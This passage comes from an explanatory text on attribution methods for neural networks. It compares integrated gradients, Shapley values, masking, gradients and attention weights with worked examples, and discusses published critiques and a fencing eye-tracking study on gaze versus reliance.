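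The integrated gradients scores for all the inputs add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. However, the baseline has to represent missing information, just as a mask does, so a black baseline causes the same problem as a black mask. In the earlier example, it gives the dark tyre a score of −0.4, the same misleading result as painting the tyre black. A pixel that is already black always scores zero, even if the network's output depends on it.

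### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the model's score:

1. Start with everything hidden.
2. Reveal the parts one at a time, and record how much the score changes as each one appears.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the changes for each part.

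With *v*(*S*) for the score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible, and *n* for the number of parts, the same calculation is:

Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*) × sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / (number of sets without *i* of the same size as *S*)

A part's removal effect is the change in score when that part is added last. The change when it is added first is its isolation effect minus the score for a blank input. In the earlier photograph of a cow, the head had a removal effect of 0.35, and showing it alone raised the probability of "cow" by 0.68, from 0.02 for a blank input to 0.70. If the picture is divided into only the head and everything else, the head's Shapley value is the average of 0.35 and 0.68, or 0.515. The Shapley value for the rest of the picture is 0.415, and the two values add up to 0.93, the difference between the scores for the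 full picture and the blank one.

With ten parts, the first and last positions each carry a tenth of the weight, and the other eight tenths come from orders in which some parts are already visible and others are not. Computing exact values requires the score for every subset of parts, which means 1,024 runs for ten parts and over a million for twenty. Most software therefore samples some subsets and estimates the rest.

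### What the two-cue example shows

An earlier section introduced two simple models. One gives a score of 1 when either of two cues is visible (*a* + *b* − *ab*), and the other only when both are (*ab*). With both cues visible, each cue gets these scores:

| Score for each cue | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 1 |
| Isolation effect | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
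| Integrated gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gradient for *a* is 1 − *b* in the first model and *b* in the second, so when *b* is visible, it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The gradient matches the effect of removing *a* here because the score changes linearly as one cue fades and the other stays fixed. In the logo example, the score did not change linearly, and the gradient and removal effect differed.

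Integrated gradients follow a path along which both cues grow from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for *a* falls steadily from 1 to 0 in the first model, where either cue is enough, and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the second, which needs both. It averages 1/2 in each model. The Shapley value for *a* is also 1/2 in each, because it averages the effect of adding *a* before *b* with the effect of adding it after. Those effects are 1 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 1 in the second. A score of 1/2 for each cue therefore doesn't show whether the model needs both cues or either one, but the removal and isolation effects together do.

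Averaging helps in the earlier case of a model that needs either *a* and *b* together or *c* and *d* together. Each cue has removal and isolation effects of zero but a Shapley value of 1/4. Integrated gradients also give each cue 1/4, so both methods find cues that testing single parts would miss.

Shapley values can also be zero for cues that a model relies on and a removal test would find. Suppose a model gives a form a score of 1, meaning inconsistent, when exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and 0 otherwise. On a form with both boxes ticked, the score is 0, and hiding either tick raises it to 1. But each tick's Shapley value is zero, because it averages the effect of adding that tick first, which raises the score by 1, and adding it second, which lowers the score by 1.

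### Twenty-six methods and three choices

Many attribution methods are masking experiments with a different way of adding up the results. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it watches, and how it summarises the results. These are some examples:

| Method | How it removes a part | Output watched | Summary |
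|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square | Fixed colour | Prediction for one input | Hide one part |
| RISE | Black | Prediction for one input | Average score when the part is visible |
| LIME for images | Fixed values | Prediction for one input | Weights of a linear fit |
| SHAP, a family of Shapley methods | Draws from the data | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a dataset | Hide one part |
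| Univariate predictors | New model for each input | Error over a dataset | Show one part |

The last row is a partial-input baseline, which measures availability. The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could combine them into more than 60 new methods. They compared 30 combinations on 256 predictions about people's income. The results changed a lot when they switched the summary from Shapley values to RISE's average, or when they replaced missing values with a fixed default instead of draws from the data. A paper that reports "Shapley values" without saying what replaced the missing parts omits one of the choices that determined its results.

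One of their experiments, on handwritten digits, shows how these choices can interact. They trained a second model to reproduce the first model's output from partly hidden digits, which approximates filling in the hidden pixels based on the visible ones. Hiding single pixels then had almost no effect and produced a noisy map, probably because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Showing single pixels, or calculating Shapley values, gave much clearer maps. The conditional draws in the meadow example hid the classifier's reliance on the background for the same reason.

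Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and co-workers compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Methods that disagree can all be correct, as in the two-cue example, where the removal and isolation effects are opposites. But because they disagree, an experimenter who tries several methods and keeps the most convincing map can find support for many different suspicions.

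### Maps that hardly change when the weights do

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps for images depend on the network at all. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards, and recalculated the maps at each stage. Randomizing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

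Maps from plain gradients changed when the network's layers were randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions where the last convolutional layer supports the chosen class. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, gave practically the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

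Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They trace the visible outline to the formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the input, so even a random gradient produces a map that shows the bird.

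A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated-gradient maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

Two replies from 2021 narrow the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps was close to zero once the last layer was randomized. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' signed result and suggests that the problem lies partly in how people display and read the maps.

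*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map can hardly highlight anything else, whichever network produced it. The study therefore placed two objects in each picture and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second, so the cue that determined each network's correct label was known. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network was trained to name, and their maps differed from those of a random network.

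Guided backpropagation can therefore locate a cue in some settings, despite failing the original test. But telling two separate objects apart is a coarse test, and most suspected cues overlap with the object or lie close to it. To test a method on a particular kind of image, an experimenter can plant a cue of the same size and position as the suspected one, train a network to use it, and check whether the method finds it.

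### What the scores cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem concerns the effect of small changes to an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's score. Suppose income is a model's only input, and the model scores 0 for an income of zero and 1 for this applicant's income. An attribution method that satisfies completeness must then give income an attribution of 1, the difference between the two scores. The score might rise steadily with income in one model, while in another it rises to 2 at half the applicant's income and then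 falls to 1 at the applicant's actual income. Slightly more income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, but the attribution is the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, provided that the models can be flexible enough, as most neural networks are. They express the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between the two behaviours:

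sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the test detects, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the test correctly rejects, both for the worst-case model. The attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on each. The plain gradient can be perfectly accurate if the change is small enough, because it does not depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

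Bilodeau and colleagues examined how often the problem arises beyond the worst case. They prove that, in a simple family of one-input models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one input at a time within 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying whether an input should go up or down and whether it mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

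The image result is narrow because each "input" was a single pixel, which rarely carries a cue that anyone would name. A method that fails to predict a pixel's effect might still rank whole regions sensibly. The result for tables is more worrying because people do draw conclusions about single columns. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the outcome, an inference that can fail for the reason shown by the form with two ticks.

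Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs, and a masking experiment is one way to do this. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem does not cover methods like theirs, which learn an order of importance by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect on a chosen output. They argue that this is the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues asked for. The reply is reasonable, but it applies only to methods that learn from interventions, not to integrated gradients or SHAP.

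*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying on the first input and the other on the second. A faithful ranking has to change from one run to the next. Masking results can change in the same way, so a finding that a model relies on an input applies to the model tested and may not hold after retraining.

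### Grading attributions by masking

Nobody can look up which parts a network really relied on, so researchers often grade attribution methods with masks. They rank the parts of an image by their attribution scores and draw two curves:

- **Deletion:** hide the parts from the most important to the least important, and record the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the average should be low.
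- **Insertion:** start with everything hidden and reveal the parts in the same order. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so the average should be high.

Suppose we divide a picture of a dog into four parts. As we reveal the parts one at a time, the model's probability for "dog" is 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, an average of 0.84. As we hide them one at a time, it is 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, an average of 0.17. Many studies subtract the second average from the first and call the result faithfulness, which is 0.67 here.

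Subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average can hide differences in how models use cues. In the two-cue example, if either cue is enough, insertion averages 1 and deletion averages 0.5. If both cues are needed, insertion averages 0.5 and deletion averages 0. The difference is 0.5 in both cases. Reporting the two averages separately avoids this problem.

A more serious problem is that the grading itself is a masking experiment and needs a replacement for the hidden parts. Covert and colleagues graded explanations of 100 handwritten digits to find out how much this matters. One set of Shapley values replaced hidden pixels with zeros, and the other used the second model described earlier, trained on partly hidden digits. They then graded both sets with each kind of replacement. They measured the model's error instead of its probability, so a good ranking gives high values for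 deletion and low ones for insertion:

| Replacement used in grading | Measure | Explanation made with zeros | Explanation made with second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Deletion (higher is better) | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Zeros | Insertion (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Second model | Deletion (higher is better) | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Second model | Insertion (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.014 |

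Each explanation scored higher than the others when the grading replaced pixels the same way the explanation did. Covert and colleagues also graded the explanations with a new model trained on digits with missing pixels. The explanation made with the second model again scored highest, but they note that this test measures how much information the pixels contain, not how faithful the explanation is to the original model.

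Missingness bias also affects the deletion score. If a network tends to classify images with black squares as crossword puzzles, a ranking can get a good deletion score by placing the squares where they look most like a crossword, because the network's score for "dog" will fall quickly whether or not the blacked-out pixels showed the dog.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take the scores at face value and optimise them directly. They train a second network to rank the pixels of any image for a given classifier:

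1. The ranking network gives every pixel a score.
2. The program picks a random number *k* and keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels.
3. It fills the rest with black, blur or random noise.
4. Training adjusts the ranking network so that the classifier gives its original answer a higher probability.

Because *k* varies, the network learns a ranking that works at every point on the insertion curve. The next table gives the insertion average minus the deletion average. The first column covers four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, with blur for insertion and black for deletion. The others show how the choice of replacement affected the results for one classifier, ConvNeXt:

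| Method | Four classifiers | ConvNeXt, noise | ConvNeXt, black | ConvNeXt, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ranking network | 0.494 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Plain gradients averaged 0.294. The ranking network came first on three of the four classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where RISE did best. It was also roughly 3,000 times as fast as RISE, because it predicts a ranking instead of running the classifier on thousands of masks.

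Møller and colleagues acknowledge that these scores depend on the replacement. They point out that the order of the methods stayed the same with all three fills, and that training with several fills should prevent the ranking network from exploiting any one of them. But the network was trained with the same three fills used in the comparison. A generated fill, which was not used in training, would be a harder test.

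They also report that the ranking network needed to delete 16.8 per cent of the pixels to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2 per cent for RISE and 31.3 per cent for integrated gradients. This test also masks pixels, replacing them with black, so it adds little independent support. In two tests without masks, small amounts of noise in the image changed the network's maps less than those of any other method, and randomising the classifier's weights changed the network's maps almost completely. A method could pass both tests and still rank the wrong pixels first, but a method that ignored the classifier would fail the second.

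A single ranking also assumes that the best set of *n* parts is always contained in the best set of *n* + 1. Suppose one cue gives a score of 0.6 alone, while two others give 0.1 each alone but 1 together. The first cue is the best single cue, but the other two are the best pair, so no single ranking can produce both sets. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is probably unrealistic for many models, but argue that any method that presents one map makes it implicitly.

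Arora and colleagues use a similar procedure on components inside language models, such as attention heads. On a benchmark that grades rankings by overwriting the lower-ranked components, their method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Their training objective also closely resembles the benchmark's grading procedure. That helps if the goal is to find a small set of components that preserves an answer. The score is weaker evidence about which components the model normally uses because, as with minimal sufficient inputs, a set that is enough to preserve an answer may not be what the model usually relies on.

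### Gaze and reliance in fencing

Sports scientists also have a quick alternative to masking, which is to track a viewer's eyes and assume that people use what they look at. Hagemann, Schorer and colleagues (2010) tested that assumption in *Visual perception in fencing* by combining eye tracking with masks. The 62 participants were 15 of Germany's top 60 fencers, 15 regional competitors and 32 sports students with no fencing experience. Each watched 405 short clips of attacks that stopped 40, 80 or 120 ms before the weapon landed, and predicted which of five places it would hit, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

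In some of the clips, a black spot or a patch of background covered part of the attacker. The two kinds of replacement gave similar results, so Hagemann and colleagues combined them:

| Region hidden | Experts | Regional fencers | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 57.2% | 55.5% | 41.6% |
| Trunk and attacking arm | 50.0% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Upper legs | 57.1% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| Lower legs | 54.5% | 52.8% | 40.4% |

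Hiding the trunk and arm made both groups of fencers less accurate than the other masks did, but made no difference to novices. Experts scored only 52.6 per cent with nothing hidden, but those clips came in a separate block, so comparing the masks with each other is fairer than comparing them with the unmasked clips. The trunk-and-arm mask was large and also covered the weapon, so the result does not show whether fencers relied on the body, the arm or the blade.

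Hagemann and colleagues analysed the gaze of 21 participants frame by frame. When nothing was hidden, novices directed about half of their fixations at the trunk and weapon. A gaze map would therefore have suggested that they relied on this region, but hiding it did not worsen their performance. Experts looked at the upper trunk more than novices did, and their gaze and masking results agreed.

Masking also changed where people looked. When the trunk was hidden, experts' fixations on the upper legs rose from 6 to 23 per cent, and those of regional fencers from 13 to 24 per cent. They may have picked up information there that they would normally have ignored. If so, the fall in accuracy understates how much they usually rely on the trunk. In Abernethy and Russell's badminton study, by contrast, people kept looking where the racket should have been. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that gaze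 does not necessarily show what information people pick up, but that researchers should still record it in masking studies to detect this kind of compensation.

### Attention weights and human gaze as evidence

Attention weights are the closest thing a transformer has to gaze. At each position, an attention head gives the other positions weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions. Researchers can read the weights from a single run, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on that position.

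A position's effect depends on both its attention weight and the information the head takes from it. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. At full weight, the information from the first would add 0.1 to the right answer's score, and the information from the second would add 5. The first word therefore contributes 0.08 and the second 1.0. By the later layers, a position also holds information from elsewhere in the text, so a large weight on a word's position may have little to do with that word. Wang and Lu's swaps inside image classifiers showed how far a cue's influence can spread from its original position.

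The direct test of whether a model relies on a word is to block attention to the word, or change it, and see whether the answer changes. The fencing study suggests recording the attention weights in both the original and altered runs. If attention shifts to a second passage when the first is missing, the second is a good candidate for a substitute cue, and the next test should hide both.

Some researchers compare a model's attribution maps with human gaze instead. Stefani and colleagues did this for three types of image network and three tasks: identifying birds, reading chest X-rays and recognising facial expressions. They treated records of where people looked as the ground truth and measured how closely the maps matched them. The results depended a good deal on the measure used. For one type of network, the maps covered almost the same areas as the gaze records but had almost no correlation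 with how long people looked at each place.

A close match between an attribution map and human gaze is poor evidence that the map shows which cues the model uses. Novice fencers looked at things they did not measurably use, and a network may use cues that people never look at. If a network identifies birds by the water behind them, an accurate map will highlight the water and score worse against human gaze than an inaccurate map that highlights the bird.

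### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Model runs for *n* parts | Cues that work together | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | Does the score fall when this part is missing? | Output | *n* + 1 | Found by hiding groups | Zero when another cue can take over |
| Isolation effect | Is this part enough by itself? | Output | *n* + 1, including a blank input | Found by showing groups | Zero when the cue needs a partner |
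| Gradient | Would a tiny change matter? | Weights | One forwards and one backwards | Reflected only near this input | Zero when the score has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from the baseline divide among the parts? | Weights | One forwards and one backwards per step | Merged into the single scores | Depends on the baseline |
| Shapley value | What does this part add on average, over all orders? | Output | 2ⁿ, or fewer with sampling | Merged into the single scores | Same value for different mechanisms |
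| Attention weights | Which positions does this head draw on? | Internal values | One | Not shown | Large weight on content with no effect |

When a suspected cue is easy to outline, the removal effect is the most direct measure of reliance on it. If the removal effect is zero, the isolation effect shows whether another cue might have substituted for the one removed. Measuring both takes only a few runs per input and works with models that return only an answer.

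Gradients are most useful when the input has thousands of parts and there is no prior guess about which ones matter. They take little enough compute to run on a whole dataset, and a region that scores highly in many examples is worth masking. Singh and Chaudhary's study of test-like wording used gradients first, then masking. A low gradient is not enough to rule out a region, especially when the model is very confident. Integrated gradients with two different baselines are better for a second search.

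Shapley values suit questions about dividing credit where the shares have to add up to the total, such as how much of a predicted house price comes from each feature. They also help when cues may work in groups that nobody has thought to test. If several parts have clearly positive Shapley values but removal effects near zero, the experimenter should hide them together.
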